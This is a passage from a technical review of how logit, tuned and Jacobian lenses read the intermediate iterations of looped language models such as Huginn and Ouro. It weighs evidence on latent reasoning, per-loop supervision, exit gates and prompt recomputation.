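The graph experiments show that the logit lens can follow a chain through a looped model that was never trained on written steps. So a general inability of the lens to read loops does not explain the null result on Huginn. But the small models had several advantages over Huginn.

Their training probably helped make the intermediate states readable. It mixed chains of different lengths, so an entity that was an intermediate result in one prompt was the final answer in another. A chain of three relations, for example, trained the re-read model to make the third entity readable at the answer marker. In a longer chain, the same weights carry out the same early steps, so they are likely to leave the third entity in the same form. Huginn's training also varied the number of iterations, but the target after "2 × 3 + 1 =" is 7, not the intermediate 6, regardless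 of how many iterations have run.

The carry model was also easier to read because it was never trained to predict anything at the relation positions. The state there could hold an entity in a form that the output head can read. In Huginn and Ouro, the same state has to hold both an intermediate result and a next-token prediction, so readings at these positions are likely to be much less clean than 0.95.

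CODI's results carry over less well, because its training on written solutions may have taught it to store steps in readable form. When Liang and Pan tested this on 31-step chains, the late intermediate results stayed readable if they removed only the term that aligned the two modes, but disappeared if they also removed the training on written steps. But an ordinary three-layer transformer trained only on final answers also showed a full chain, with each result at the position of the next input. In a five-layer version, the chain was almost invisible.

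Huginn and Ouro learned to use their loops while predicting ordinary text, without a teacher that tied their hidden states to worked solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that vocabulary lenses may be ineffective on such models. Outside arithmetic, even models with separate latent thoughts can be hard to read. In *Lapras* (2026), a model answers questions about time series after six such thoughts. On the example shown, the logit lens spread its probability for each thought as widely as if about 22 tokens were equally likely, and the readings did not form a shortened version of the written reasoning.

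## How training and further iterations change the prediction that is read

Huginn and Ouro were both trained on ordinary text, but Ouro was also trained to predict the next token at the end of every iteration. A logit lens applied there therefore decodes a state from which Ouro was trained to make a prediction. The result is Ouro's current prediction of the next token, and a change in that prediction between iterations is not necessarily a step in a line of reasoning.

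### Readable by design

Wang and Reid measured this effect by applying the plain logit lens to Ouro-2.6B on Wikipedia text. They calculated the KL divergence between the prediction at the end of each of the first three iterations and the model's final prediction, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The last row below shows what each figure would mean if the final prediction gave one token all the probability.

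| End of iteration | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the final prediction, in nats | 1.7 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Probability the lens would give that one token | 0.18 | 0.61 | 0.90 |

The lens's top token matched the final top token 60 to 92 per cent of the time, with the highest match after iteration 3. However, one layer before the end of iteration 4, the divergence was 0.8 nats, higher than at the end of iteration 2.

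Wang and Reid instead counted how often the lens's top token matched the token the model produced next, using eight chat prompts. In Ouro, the two matched at 1 to 7 per cent of positions in the middle of iterations and at 64 to 71 per cent at the loop ends. Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer model, never exceeded 9 per cent between layers 8 and 40. Huginn stayed between 15 and 25 per cent throughout its loop and rose to 63 per cent in the coda. Huginn's states inside the loop are therefore easier to read than Ouro's mid-iteration states or those Qwen layers, but much harder to read than Ouro's loop ends.

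Wang and Reid suggest that training Huginn with random iteration counts also made its intermediate states more readable, though less strongly than per-loop supervision would, because the output layers had to work with states from many depths. A readable intermediate state is therefore not proof that a model was trained with per-loop supervision.

This explanation is plausible for the state after R4, but it can't be complete, because the lens finds the next token about as often after R1, R2 and R3, whose outputs never went directly to the coda in training. Training two copies of Huginn, one with random iteration counts and one with a fixed count, would show how much the random counts contribute.

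### What the loss rewards

Per-loop supervision also makes intermediate results harder to find. For 2 × 3 + 1, the correct next token is 7 at every iteration. If iteration 2 ends with a probability of 0.85 for "6" and 0.14 for "7", its loss is −ln 0.14, or 1.97 nats. With the two probabilities swapped, the loss is 0.16. Training therefore penalises Ouro for predicting 6 at the end of a loop, even if the next iteration depends on it. The state can still hold the 6 in a direction that barely affects the output head. A tuned lens has a similar bias towards the final answer, but in Ouro the bias is in the model itself.

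Such readings are hard to interpret. When Wang and Reid gave Ouro the sum 47 + 38, which is 85, the prediction read at the end of each iteration was "eighty" from iteration 2 onwards. This might be a partial result, with the tens worked out but not the units, or a guess that is nearly right.

Training with a loss on the final answer alone removes the penalty, but Le and colleagues point out that the intermediate states then have no explicit targets. *Shared Weights, Selected Computations* (Wu, Hu and Zhang, 2026) shows how much the intermediate predictions can vary without such targets. Its small models loop two layers and learn to follow eight links through a graph. In one model, the decoded node advanced mostly one link per iteration on one example and mostly two on another. In a version trained to finish in six iterations, it advanced at irregular speeds. Once the models reached the answer,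 they stayed there, even when run for extra iterations.

Wu and colleagues also trained five pairs of models that differed in how the loss treated intermediate predictions. They then froze each model and trained a small linear layer to steer its next iteration towards a chosen node. The moves this layer could produce depended on how the model had been trained. Supervision therefore affects what a loop learns to compute, as well as how easily a lens can read it.

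Training also affects when the answer appears. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) trained small models that loop four layers six times to do arithmetic modulo 23 with up to ten operations. One version weighted every iteration equally in the loss. Another favoured early predictions, with weights of 0.30, 0.21, 0.15, 0.10, 0.07 and 0.17. Over three training runs, the equally weighted version needed an average of 4.5 iterations to reach 95 per cent accuracy, and the version that favoured early predictions needed 2.5.

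Both versions had the same task, layers and maximum number of iterations. Whether an answer becomes readable at iteration 2 therefore depends on the loss weights as well as on the difficulty of the problem. Le and colleagues note that emphasising early predictions may make the final ones worse. That didn't happen here, since only the version with early weights reached 99 per cent.

### The claim that Ouro's loop ends are faithful

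When they released Ouro in October 2025, Zhu and colleagues argued that decoding the state at the end of each loop gives "a faithful snapshot of what the model currently represents", because per-loop supervision applies the loss directly to that state.

The token decoded at an iteration is exactly what Ouro would predict if it stopped there. The loss measures only how well the output head can predict the next token from the state, but the state must also carry everything that later iterations need, including the prompt, which Ouro receives only once. A list of likely next tokens omits most of this information.

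Zhu and colleagues define faithful reasoning as a process that is procedurally correct and that causes the answer, so that altering an intermediate state alters the answer accordingly. They wrote that they could not manipulate Ouro's latent process, so they looked for indirect evidence.

They used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset that asks whether two short questions mean the same thing. Many pairs are ambiguous. One asks how to prepare for the "Union Public Service Commission" and how to prepare for "civil service", for example. The team reasoned that a model which settles on an answer at once and then rationalises it would keep the same label throughout. They ran Ouro-1.4B on 1,000 pairs and compared its labels at different iterations:

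- Iterations 2 and 3 gave the same label for 551 pairs (55.1 per cent).
- Iterations 2 and 4 gave the same label for 361 pairs (36.1 per cent).
- From iteration 4 onwards, each iteration agreed with the next on nearly all pairs.

The team also trained linear probes on the hidden states after each layer to predict the label at the end of iterations 2, 3 and 4. They scored the probes by ROC AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of the two labels. The score rose quickly within an iteration, so the probes could soon predict the label that iteration would give. The score partly fell back at the start of the next iteration. Probes on the state at the end of one iteration did not reliably predict the label at the end of the next.

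For comparison, they examined Qwen3-4B-Thinking, an ordinary model that writes out its reasoning. A probe on its output scores predicted the eventual answer with a ROC AUC of 0.99, and they concluded that the written reasoning hardly affected the result. They interpreted Ouro's changing labels as a sign of a faithful process.

### Why a changing answer is not enough

Iterations 2 and 4 agree less often than two sets of coin-toss labels would, which is about half the time. Labels also change after iteration 3. Of the 551 pairs on which iterations 2 and 3 agree, at most 361 can have kept their label at iteration 4, so at least 190 changed.

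A general shift towards one label could produce these numbers. If the prediction at iteration 2 were "True" for all 1,000 pairs and the prediction at iteration 4 were "True" for 361 of them, the agreement would be 36.1 per cent, even though the predictions at iteration 2 did not distinguish between the pairs. A reader could detect such a shift from counts of each label at each iteration, but not from the agreement figures alone.

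The test can also give misleading results. If a model picked its label at random at every iteration, its labels would differ between iterations half the time, so it would look faithful. The test would also make a model look as if it were rationalising when it had worked out the right label in the first iteration and kept it.

The probe results have a similar limitation. In an ordinary transformer, a probe on an early layer can also fail to predict the final answer, because the later layers haven't run yet. The failure in Ouro shows that each iteration computes something new, but not that iteration 3 builds on the provisional label from iteration 2. Iteration 3 might instead recompute the label from the prompt information still in the state and overwrite the old one.

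The experiment is decent evidence against Ouro fixing its label early and only confirming it afterwards. To meet Zhu and colleagues' own definition, an experiment would have to change the provisional label in the state, leave the two questions unchanged, and test whether the later label changes as expected.

Wu and colleagues lightly fine-tuned Ouro-2.6B on stories in which people pass a letter along, and questions about who holds it after a given number of transfers. They then froze the model and trained a linear layer to modify its states before iterations 2, 3 and 4. On questions with eight transfers, the number of correct answers rose from 0 to 251 out of 256. The states between iterations therefore control the answer, at least in this fine-tuned version. But the team changed the states as a whole rather than editing a decoded word, so the result doesn't show that the words decoded at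 the end of each iteration are the steps Ouro reasons with.

### When the tokens of a reply settle

Olszowiec and colleagues reported in October 2026 that most of Ouro's predictions hardly change. They had eight looped models write replies to maths problems, arithmetic questions, safety prompts and questions about short passages. For every token in a reply, they recorded the model's top choice after each iteration, and they counted the token as settled from the first iteration after which that choice never changed.

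| Model | Settled at iteration 1 | 90 per cent settled by |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro (four versions), Parcae, Rec-OLMo | 76–89% | iteration 2 or 3 on most datasets |
| LoopUS | 33% | iteration 2 |
| Huginn | 33% | iterations 8 to 11 of 16 |

Rec-OLMo and LoopUS are ordinary models that researchers converted into looped ones. In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73 to 88 per cent of the total change in the probabilities came after the top-ranked token had stopped changing, and that token's lead over the second kept growing. For most tokens, then, further iterations make the model more confident in its existing top choice, as the refinement account predicts.

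Olszowiec and colleagues ran Ouro for six iterations, two more than in its training. The extra iterations can't have inflated the figures for tokens settled at the first iteration, because those tokens had to keep the same top choice through all six. The team ran Huginn for 16 iterations, half the average in its training, and a longer run would have given the top choices more chances to change.

Huginn takes many more iterations to settle than Ouro, but each one applies far fewer layers. After 8 to 11 iterations, Huginn has applied 36 to 48 layers, counting the prelude and coda. Ouro-1.4B has applied 48 after its second iteration and 72 after its third. Measured in layers, Huginn settles at least as early. Layer count doesn't fully explain how early a model settles, though. Rec-OLMo settles more than three-quarters of its tokens after only 14 layers, which may be because it started as an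 ordinary model.

Olszowiec and colleagues obtained the high figure for Ouro by reading the first iteration on text that the model had written with all its iterations, so the figure does not mean that one iteration is nearly enough. When the first iteration predicts the 50th token correctly, it does so from 49 tokens that were chosen using all the iterations. A model that stopped after one iteration at every token would soon write a different text. The team left that case for future work.

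In Zhu and colleagues' tests, Ouro-1.4B-Thinking, the version tuned to write out long reasoning, solved 2.2 per cent of OlympiadBench problems with one iteration per token and 71.6 per cent with four, which suggests how much the later iterations matter. If 85 per cent of tokens settled at the first iteration, independently of one another, the chance that all 100 tokens of a short solution did so would be less than one in ten million.

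### Easy and hard tokens

Zhu and colleagues found that labels change often, while Olszowiec and colleagues found that tokens rarely do. Both results can be true of the same model, because most tokens in a written reply are much easier to predict than the labels in the Quora test. Each of those labels is for a pair of questions, many of them ambiguous, and the model gives it without writing out any reasoning first. If a reply of 100 tokens contains one such label with a 36 per cent chance of keeping its early prediction, and 99 other tokens with an 85 per cent chance of keeping theirs, the average is still 84.5 per cent.

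Other results fit this explanation. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Ouro-1.4B's accuracy rose from 41 per cent after one iteration to 67 per cent after four, so at least a quarter of its answers changed. Olszowiec and colleagues also found that Ouro's predictions settle later for tokens in the user's prompt than for tokens in its own reply. The user's words are harder for the model to predict than its own. Wang and Reid's figures show a similar contrast between Wikipedia text and chat prompts. On Wikipedia text, the prediction at the first loop end is still 1.7 nats from the final one, while on the chat prompts every loop end gives the next token an average probability between 0.61 and 0.65.

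*LoopCD* (Yu, So and Park, 2026) used the logit lens to identify hard tokens. For most tokens, the top choice's lead grew from one iteration to the next. For about 10 to 15 per cent, the model's confidence rose too early, and later iterations pushed towards a different choice. In Huginn's answers to 600 GSM8K problems, these hard tokens were often numbers, arithmetic operators, punctuation marks or words such as "So" that begin a new step.

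Hard tokens also affect the final answer more than easy ones. When Yu and colleagues replaced easy tokens at random, 31.3 per cent of correct GSM8K solutions became wrong, compared with 52.9 per cent when they replaced hard tokens. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that call for several facts, the figures were 25.9 and 71.9 per cent. An average over all tokens therefore gives the least weight to hard tokens, where a latent chain of thought would matter most.

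This may be why Olszowiec and colleagues found that the models' predictions did not change more often on harder competition problems. The average number of changes per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest levels. A solution to a hard problem still consists mostly of words that are easy to predict. The exception was Huginn on plain arithmetic, where digits make up more of the text. Its average rose from 1.3 changes per token with one-digit numbers to 1.7 with three-digit numbers.

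Yu and colleagues turned the early readings into a method for choosing better tokens. It takes the probability of each token v after the last iteration and after an earlier one, and combines them:

score(v) = ln p_last(v) − λ × ln p_early(v)

Suppose the correct digit is 9, and λ is 0.3. After an early iteration, "0" has a probability of 0.60 and "9" has 0.10. After the last iteration, "0" has 0.45 and "9" has 0.40, so ordinary decoding would pick "0". The method favours tokens whose probability has risen, so it gives "0" a score of −0.65 and "9" a score of −0.23, and picks "9".

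With iteration 8 as the early reading, the method raised Huginn's score on GSM8K from 33.2 to 36.4 per cent. Applying it only to hard tokens, about a tenth of the total, gave 35.7 per cent, while applying it only to the rest gave 34.7 per cent. A separate method with the same name, from *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free*, raised Ouro-2.6B-Thinking's score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 61.9 to 73.3 per cent. These gains show that earlier predictions contain useful information about the loop's mistakes, whether or not they are steps towards the later predictions.

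### When further iterations do harm

Fu, You and colleagues (2025) found in *Think-at-Hard* that further iterations regularly turn right predictions into wrong ones, which would be rare if each iteration added a step of sound reasoning. They built an Ouro-style model from an ordinary one with 1.7 billion parameters and ran each token through its layers twice. The first pass predicted 73.1 per cent of next tokens correctly. The second pass corrected 8.7 per cent of all predictions and made 2.1 per cent wrong, which raised the share of correct predictions to 79.7 per cent.

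Fu and colleagues call the spoiled predictions "latent overthinking". An ideal rule would run the second pass only where the first was wrong and would reach 81.8 per cent, but no one can apply it in practice because it requires knowing the right token in advance.

Olszowiec and colleagues looked for the same effect by testing how well each iteration predicts the next token of the prompt, where the true token is known:

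- The base versions of Ouro did best at iteration 3 or 4, close to their training depth. Running Ouro-1.4B for six iterations lowered its accuracy from 60.5 to 58.0 per cent.
- The Thinking versions did best at iteration 1 or 2 on most datasets and then got worse.
- Huginn rose from 45.4 to 62.0 per cent. It made 95 per cent of this gain by iterations 8 to 10 and did not decline afterwards.
- Parcae and Rec-OLMo gained two to four points in the first few iterations and then stayed level.

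Predicting the wording of a maths problem is a different task from solving it, so the result for the Thinking versions need not conflict with their rise on OlympiadBench from almost nothing to over 70 per cent. Tuning a model to write long solutions may make its later iterations worse at predicting ordinary prose and better at choosing the next step of a proof. Olszowiec and colleagues say that the prediction test measures how well a model reads problems, not how well it solves them.

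More iterations eventually hurt problem solving too. Ouro-2.6B-Thinking scored 70.3 per cent on AIME 2024 with three iterations, 64.7 with four and 39.0 with eight. In the prompt test, for 3 to 11 per cent of tokens, the right token was the top choice at an earlier iteration but not at the last. A majority vote across iterations did not recover these cases, as it never beat the best single iteration.

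### Agreement and correctness

A prediction can match the final answer and still be wrong, or change from one wrong answer to another. *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models* (Luo and Yu, 2026) separated these cases for Huginn. It compared the model's top option at various iterations with its top option at iteration 32, using 128 questions from MMLU and 128 from ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions.

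| From iteration 4 to iteration 32 | MMLU | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong to right | 24 | 23 |
| Right to wrong | 7 | 27 |
| One wrong answer to another | 30 | 51 |
| Right both times | 20 | 4 |
| Same wrong answer | 47 | 23 |

On MMLU, the later iterations produced a net gain of 17 correct answers, or 13 percentage points. On ARC-Challenge, they changed 101 of the 128 answers and slightly reduced the number correct. By Zhu and colleagues' standard, all these changes would count in favour of faithful reasoning. But Huginn ended with 27 correct answers on ARC-Challenge, fewer than the 32 expected from guessing among four options, so most of the changes there look like switches from one guess to another.

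The question format may be partly to blame, because Huginn had to choose the letter of an option. When Luo and Yu scored the full text of each option, it got 49 per cent on ARC-Challenge, although on a different set of 32 questions. A lens that follows answer letters may therefore miss knowledge that the model can express in another form. In any case, the letter changed after iteration 16 for only 20 of the MMLU questions and 29 of the ARC ones.

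Luo and Yu also explain how the scores can keep changing while the answer stays the same. For each rival b of the leading option, call the leader's current advantage g and the ground that b will gain on the leader u. The leader survives if u is smaller than g for every rival. In this invented example, A stays ahead although every score changes:

| Option | Score now | Change | Final score | g | u |
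|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +2 | 7 | – | – |
| B | 4 | +2.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| C | 1 | +4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

A stayed ahead because the largest gain, 2, went to C, which was too far behind to catch up. Comparing that gain with the smallest gap, 1, would wrongly suggest that A might lose. A shift that raises all the scores equally can't change the answer, however large it is. The size of the changes from one iteration to the next is therefore a poor guide to whether the model's answer is changing.

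The team then tested whether Huginn's updates tend to keep the leading option in the lead. They reassigned the actual score changes among the four options in every possible order. On MMLU, the leader stayed ahead 82.3 per cent of the time on average with these shuffled changes, but 78.1 per cent with the real ones. On ARC-Challenge the figures were 76.5 and 69.5 per cent. Huginn's later iterations therefore displace the leader more often than shuffled changes would, which counts against the simplest refinement account, in which they only strengthen an early guess. For Ouro there was no clear difference between real and shuffled changes.

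### What the exit gate responds to

Ouro's exit gate needs no lens, so it seems to offer a separate sign of when the model has finished, but Olszowiec and colleagues found that it stops 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the top choice has settled. On Wikipedia text, the gate's average probabilities of stopping at the four iterations were 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49. Wang and Reid cite these probabilities as support for their view that Ouro has mostly converged by iteration 3.

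The gate's training could explain the delay. In its last stage, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and taught the gate to continue whenever another iteration would reduce the loss noticeably. If I is the reduction in nats, the target probability of continuing is:

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−50 × (I − 0.005)))

Suppose another iteration would raise the correct token's probability from 0.90 to 0.95. The top choice stays the same, but the loss falls by 0.054 nats, which gives the gate a target of 0.92 for continuing. The gate therefore learns to continue even when only the model's confidence would increase, so a late exit is weak evidence that the top choice was still changing.

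Popescu and colleagues compared Ouro's gate with simpler rules, such as stopping when the top option is probable enough or when the hidden state has almost stopped changing. They tested both sizes of Ouro on six benchmarks. Across these twelve comparisons, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. Most of the differences in accuracy were small. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible endings for short passages, Ouro-1.4B scored 72.8 per cent with the gate, using an average of 3.94 iterations. A rule based on the change in the hidden state scored 72.9 per cent with an average of 3.13.

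The team also used their small arithmetic models to test whether poor results came from the gate or from the states it evaluated. A gate trained together with the model sets the weights of the per-loop losses, so it influences which intermediate predictions become accurate. The team froze finished models and fitted new gates to them. The new gates worked well on models trained with fixed loss weights but brought no improvement on models trained alongside a gate, where the poor results came from the intermediate predictions themselves.

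Ouro was also trained jointly with its gate during its main training, so its loop ends may show some of the same influence. Testing this would require retraining Ouro with fixed loss weights, but Popescu and colleagues studied the released models without retraining them.

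## Reading iterations with the Jacobian lens

If Ouro computes a 6 on the way to 7, the 6 is more likely to be readable in the middle of an iteration than at the loop end, where training penalises it. But the logit lens works poorly in the middle, and a tuned lens may show the final answer instead of the 6. Wang and Reid therefore applied a newer tool, the Jacobian lens, to Ouro-2.6B and Huginn. In Ouro, it revealed an intermediate concept that does not appear in the prompt.

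### An average of derivatives

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like a tuned lens, it multiplies a hidden state by a matrix and then applies the output head, but the matrix is computed from the model's derivatives rather than trained to predict the output.

Suppose someone raises one number in a hidden state by a tiny amount and runs the rest of the model. Each number in the final state shifts a little, and the size of that shift divided by the size of the nudge is a derivative. The Jacobian matrix lists the derivatives for every pair of numbers. The team computes many such matrices and takes their average:

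Jₖ = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂hₖ(t)

Here hₖ(t) is the state after layer k at position t, and h_final(t′) is the final state at the same position or any later one. The average covers all such pairs of positions in 1,000 passages of text. To read a state h, the lens computes:

z = Norm(Jₖ × h) × W

If Jₖ were the identity matrix, this would be the logit lens. The later positions matter because a state can hold a word that the model will not need until several tokens later. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda points out that versions of the lens restricted to a single position do only slightly better than the logit lens in the team's tests.

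An invented example shows how an average derivative can differ from a trained map. A state holds 2 units of "6" and none of "7". The later layers keep the "6" and add 3 units of "7" if the state has more than 1 unit of "6". In ordinary text, the state always holds either 0 or 2 units of "6".

| | "6" | "7" |
|---|---|---|
| State now | 2 | 0 |
| Final state | 2 | 3 |
| Reading with a trained map | 2 | 3 |
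| Reading with the average derivative | 2 | 0 |

The trained map learns that 2 units of "6" occur with 3 units of "7", so it shows the answer before the model has computed it. A small change to the "6" doesn't flip the switch, so the derivative for "7" is zero and the Jacobian lens shows only "6". Nanda gives a similar explanation for why the Jacobian lens finds intermediate results that a tuned lens skips.

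This advantage depends on how the later layers work. If they turned a 6 into a 7 by swapping two numbers, the derivative would be the same swap, and the Jacobian lens would also show the 7 early. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, derive a more general limit. If hidden states follow a Gaussian distribution, the average derivative equals the best linear fit to the final states. In the switch example, a Gaussian spread of values would put some states at the threshold, where a tiny change adds all 3 units at once. These rare but huge derivatives would bring the 7 back into the reading. Yan and colleagues count any gap between the average derivative and the best fit as an error of the lens, but the gap can be useful to someone looking for the 6.

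Gurnee and colleagues tested the Jacobian lens on Anthropic's own models with six sets of prompts. Each prompt involved a known intermediate concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the predicted output. The Jacobian lens recovered these concepts more reliably than the logit lens on all six sets, and the tuned lens did worst overall. On (4 + 17) * 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 showed the pattern that Lu and colleagues had failed to find in Huginn. The 21 reached rank 1 first, the 42 some layers later, and the 49 only in the final layers.

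When Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated some of the tests on Qwen3.6-27B, the multilingual results replicated, but the arithmetic and poetry results did not. Nanda suspects that the replication contained an error or that Qwen is a weaker model than the original. Ouro and Huginn are roughly a tenth of Qwen's size, so failing to find arithmetic steps in them with the lens would be weak evidence that they take none.

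### Unrolling the loop and choosing a target

To apply the lens, Wang and Reid unroll the loop, which gives 192 layers for Ouro-2.6B and 68 for Huginn at 16 iterations. They can then use ordinary calculus to compute the derivative between any two points, including points in different iterations.

Standard recording tools attach to a layer and keep only its last state, so they silently lose the earlier iterations of a looped layer. Huginn's code can also run all its iterations with derivatives switched off, which makes every Jacobian exactly zero without an error message. Wang and Reid wrote an adapter that records each iteration separately, and they fixed Huginn's random starting state so that repeated runs matched exactly.

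They fitted the lenses on 1,000 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens each, skipping the first 16 positions. They used the same passages for Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model included for comparison.

Wang and Reid first used the model's final state as the lens's target, as Gurnee and colleagues had done. In Ouro, this lens produced punctuation for the first three iterations. They then fitted a separate lens for each iteration, with the end of that iteration as its target, and the same hidden states produced meaningful words from iteration 2 onwards. The first lens alone might have led someone to conclude that Ouro does no meaningful work until its last iteration.

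The first lens failed partly because opposite effects cancel when averaged across passages. If a nudge raises a number in the final state by 1 in half the passages and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though its effect is strong in every passage. Over short distances, the effects are mostly similar across passages. On a scale where a map that leaves the state unchanged scores 1, Ouro's average Jacobian scored 1.24 one layer before its target, but only 0.13 to 0.3 when the target was more than one iteration away.

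The distance a map covers does not fully explain whether a concept survives it. Wang and Reid tested this with the concept "Italy", which one of their riddles implies but never names. The concept survived a map across 39 layers in Qwen, but it did not survive Ouro's maps from the middle of iteration 2 to the middle of iteration 3, which span 32 to 60 layers, even though separate readings found Italy at both ends. Ouro's maps were nevertheless better than Qwen's by general measures of how well a map preserves the state.

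Wang and Reid attribute the loss to per-loop supervision. They argue that a single average map can't follow the state as it is converted into a readable form at the loop end and then back again. The explanation fits what other studies found about Ouro's loop ends, but this test followed only one concept in one riddle.

### A riddle, a fact and a sum

The riddle is the prompt "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is". Wang and Reid compared the readings from Ouro's four iterations on this prompt with those for an easy question (the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands) and for the sum 47 + 38.

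| Prompt and place of reading | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boot riddle, middle layers | boots, footwear, shoe | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Eiffel Tower, end of iteration | Paris | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| 47 + 38, middle layers | not settled | not settled | not settled | answer settles |

In the riddle, the first iteration shows only the literal meaning of "boot". Italy appears in the second. The word isn't in the prompt, so the model can't have copied it. A person solving the riddle would also have to think of Italy before naming its currency. This is much closer to a latent chain of thought than anything Lu and colleagues saw in Huginn.

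However, the readings show when Italy appears but not when the currency does, so they can't establish that Italy came first. The change from footwear to Italy also fits the refinement account, in which the model replaces a shallow interpretation with a better one.

The other two prompts add little evidence of intermediate steps. Paris is already the top token at the end of the first iteration and stays there in later ones, so any step through France would have to occur within the first 48 layers. For the sum, "eighty" appears at the end of each iteration from iteration 2 on, but the answer doesn't settle in the middle layers until iteration 4. The readings don't show Ouro adding the units or carrying the 1.

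Wang and Reid also tried a chat version of the riddle, which asked what currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly replied "the Italian lira". To track concepts, they approximated each hidden state as a sum of up to 25 word vectors from the lens and counted how often a given word received a substantial weight. The count for Italy rose with every iteration, from 177 to 390. The count for "euro", a tempting wrong answer, peaked at 259 in iteration 2 and then fell to 188.

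These numbers suggest that two ideas compete and one gradually wins. This pattern fits refinement or parallel computation at least as well as a sequence of steps. The numbers also include positions in the reply, which contains the word "Italian", so part of the rise may come from the model preparing to write its answer.

Wang and Reid conclude from three prompts, one of each kind, that harder tasks take more iterations to settle. Three prompts can't establish this, particularly when the researchers chose which words to track. Olszowiec and colleagues find that predictions hardly switch more often on harder maths problems, which points the other way. Their result concerns predicted tokens, not unspoken concepts, so both findings can be true, but theirs covers far more text.

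A better test would use several hundred riddles, with the intermediate word for each fixed in advance. Researchers could then count how often that word became readable before the answer, and compare that with the count for a related wrong word, such as "Spain" in the boot riddle.

### Huginn's sliding window

Wang and Reid began with four lenses for Huginn, targeting the ends of iterations 4, 8 and 12 and the end of the coda. They gave the model the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is" and read the same run with all four lenses.

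| Target of the lens | Iterations in which Tokyo ranked first |
|---|---|
| end of iteration 4 | 2–3 |
| end of iteration 8 | 7 |
| end of iteration 12 | 10–11 |
| end of the coda | 14–15 |

Each lens works only within about two iterations of its target. With the last lens alone, Tokyo would seem to appear near the end of the computation, but the first lens shows that it was already present by iteration 2 or 3. If the team numbers iterations from zero, as it does layers, those are the third and fourth of the sixteen iterations.

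A lens's limited range can also create a false trend. With only four targets, later layers tended to be closer to a target than earlier ones, so the number of readable concepts seemed to grow as the loop ran, as if the model were gradually building up its ideas. When the team added twelve more lenses so that every iteration had a target at its end, most of the growth disappeared. On a question about what the largest land animal eats, the number of readable concepts was 5 in the first iteration, stayed between 31 and 44 through the eleven middle iterations, and rose to 92 only in the coda.

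The extra lenses are comparable because Huginn's average maps barely depend on the iteration when the distance to the target is the same. For two lenses with targets four iterations apart, the maps from states equally far from each target had a cosine similarity of 0.9991. Shifting the comparison by one iteration lowered the similarity to 0.43.

Tokyo is the answer, and the intermediate step would be Japan. The Tokyo readings therefore show that Huginn reaches an easy answer early and keeps it, but they are not evidence for a chain of steps. In a prompt about the currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is, "French" was readable by iteration 3. That comes closer to an intermediate result, although it could also be part of an answer such as "French franc".

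On the boot riddle, the expected words were only weakly readable in Huginn, and only late in the loop. In the chat version, the model wrongly answered that the currency was the euro, and the count for Italy and related words was 5 across the whole network. We would expect this wrong answer if Huginn needs the concept of Italy and never forms it, but a single failure can't establish that.

### Recomputed from the prompt

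Tokyo might stay readable through so many iterations because Huginn computes it once and stores it in the hidden state, or because Huginn works it out again each time the loop receives the encoded prompt. Wang and Reid tested which explanation was right by changing the encoded prompt partway through a run while leaving the hidden state alone.

In the first test, they weakened the encoded prompt from a chosen iteration onwards. With the prompt at three-quarters strength, Huginn gave its usual next token for 7 or 8 of 8 prompts. At a quarter strength or less, it did so for none, even when they weakened the prompt only in the last four of the sixteen iterations. When they removed the encoded prompt from iteration 8 onwards, the answer's median rank went from 11 at iteration 7 to 2,749 at iteration 8, and then to around 40,000, no better than chance.

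A stored answer should have survived longer. But Huginn never ran without a prompt in training, so removing the prompt may have broken the computation. The second test avoids this problem by replacing the prompt instead of removing it. In the middle of a run, the team replaced one encoded prompt with another that differed in one word and had a different answer. They tested three pairs of prompts in both directions and made the switch at several iterations, as late as iteration 12.

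In all 30 cases, Huginn gave the new prompt's answer. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to rank 1 within about four. Wang and Reid conclude that Huginn continuously recomputes the answer from the prompt and has a memory of only about two iterations.

Four iterations are 16 layer applications, so these questions don't seem to need a chain that runs through the whole loop, though harder problems might. The swap shows that Huginn does not keep its old answer, but it doesn't show that the state is unused in computing the next one, because a model that worked in steps would also change its answer when its instructions changed. Receiving the prompt at every iteration doesn't rule out a chain either. The small re-read model in *Beyond the Training Horizon* also received it at every iteration, yet its next step depended on the entity in its current state.

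Olszowiec and colleagues ran a partial check on a much larger set of prompts by adding random noise to the starting state at the last prompt position. Even with noise fifty times as large as the state, Huginn and the two other models that re-read the prompt gave broken, fluent and refusing answers at about their usual rates, although the wording often changed. Ouro, which receives the prompt only once, collapsed with noise four times as large as the state and often wrote about something unrelated. This fits the idea that Huginn rebuilds what it needs from the prompt. But Huginn's training always started from random noise, so its tolerance of noise at the start is weak evidence about a result that forms halfway through.

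### Swapping the concepts

A word the lens reads from a hidden state might still play no part in the answer. Gurnee and colleagues test this by swapping concepts. The lens gives every word a direction in the hidden state. They measure how far a state extends along the directions for two words, exchange the two amounts and leave everything else unchanged. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with 8. When the team swapped "spider" for "ant", the model answered 6.

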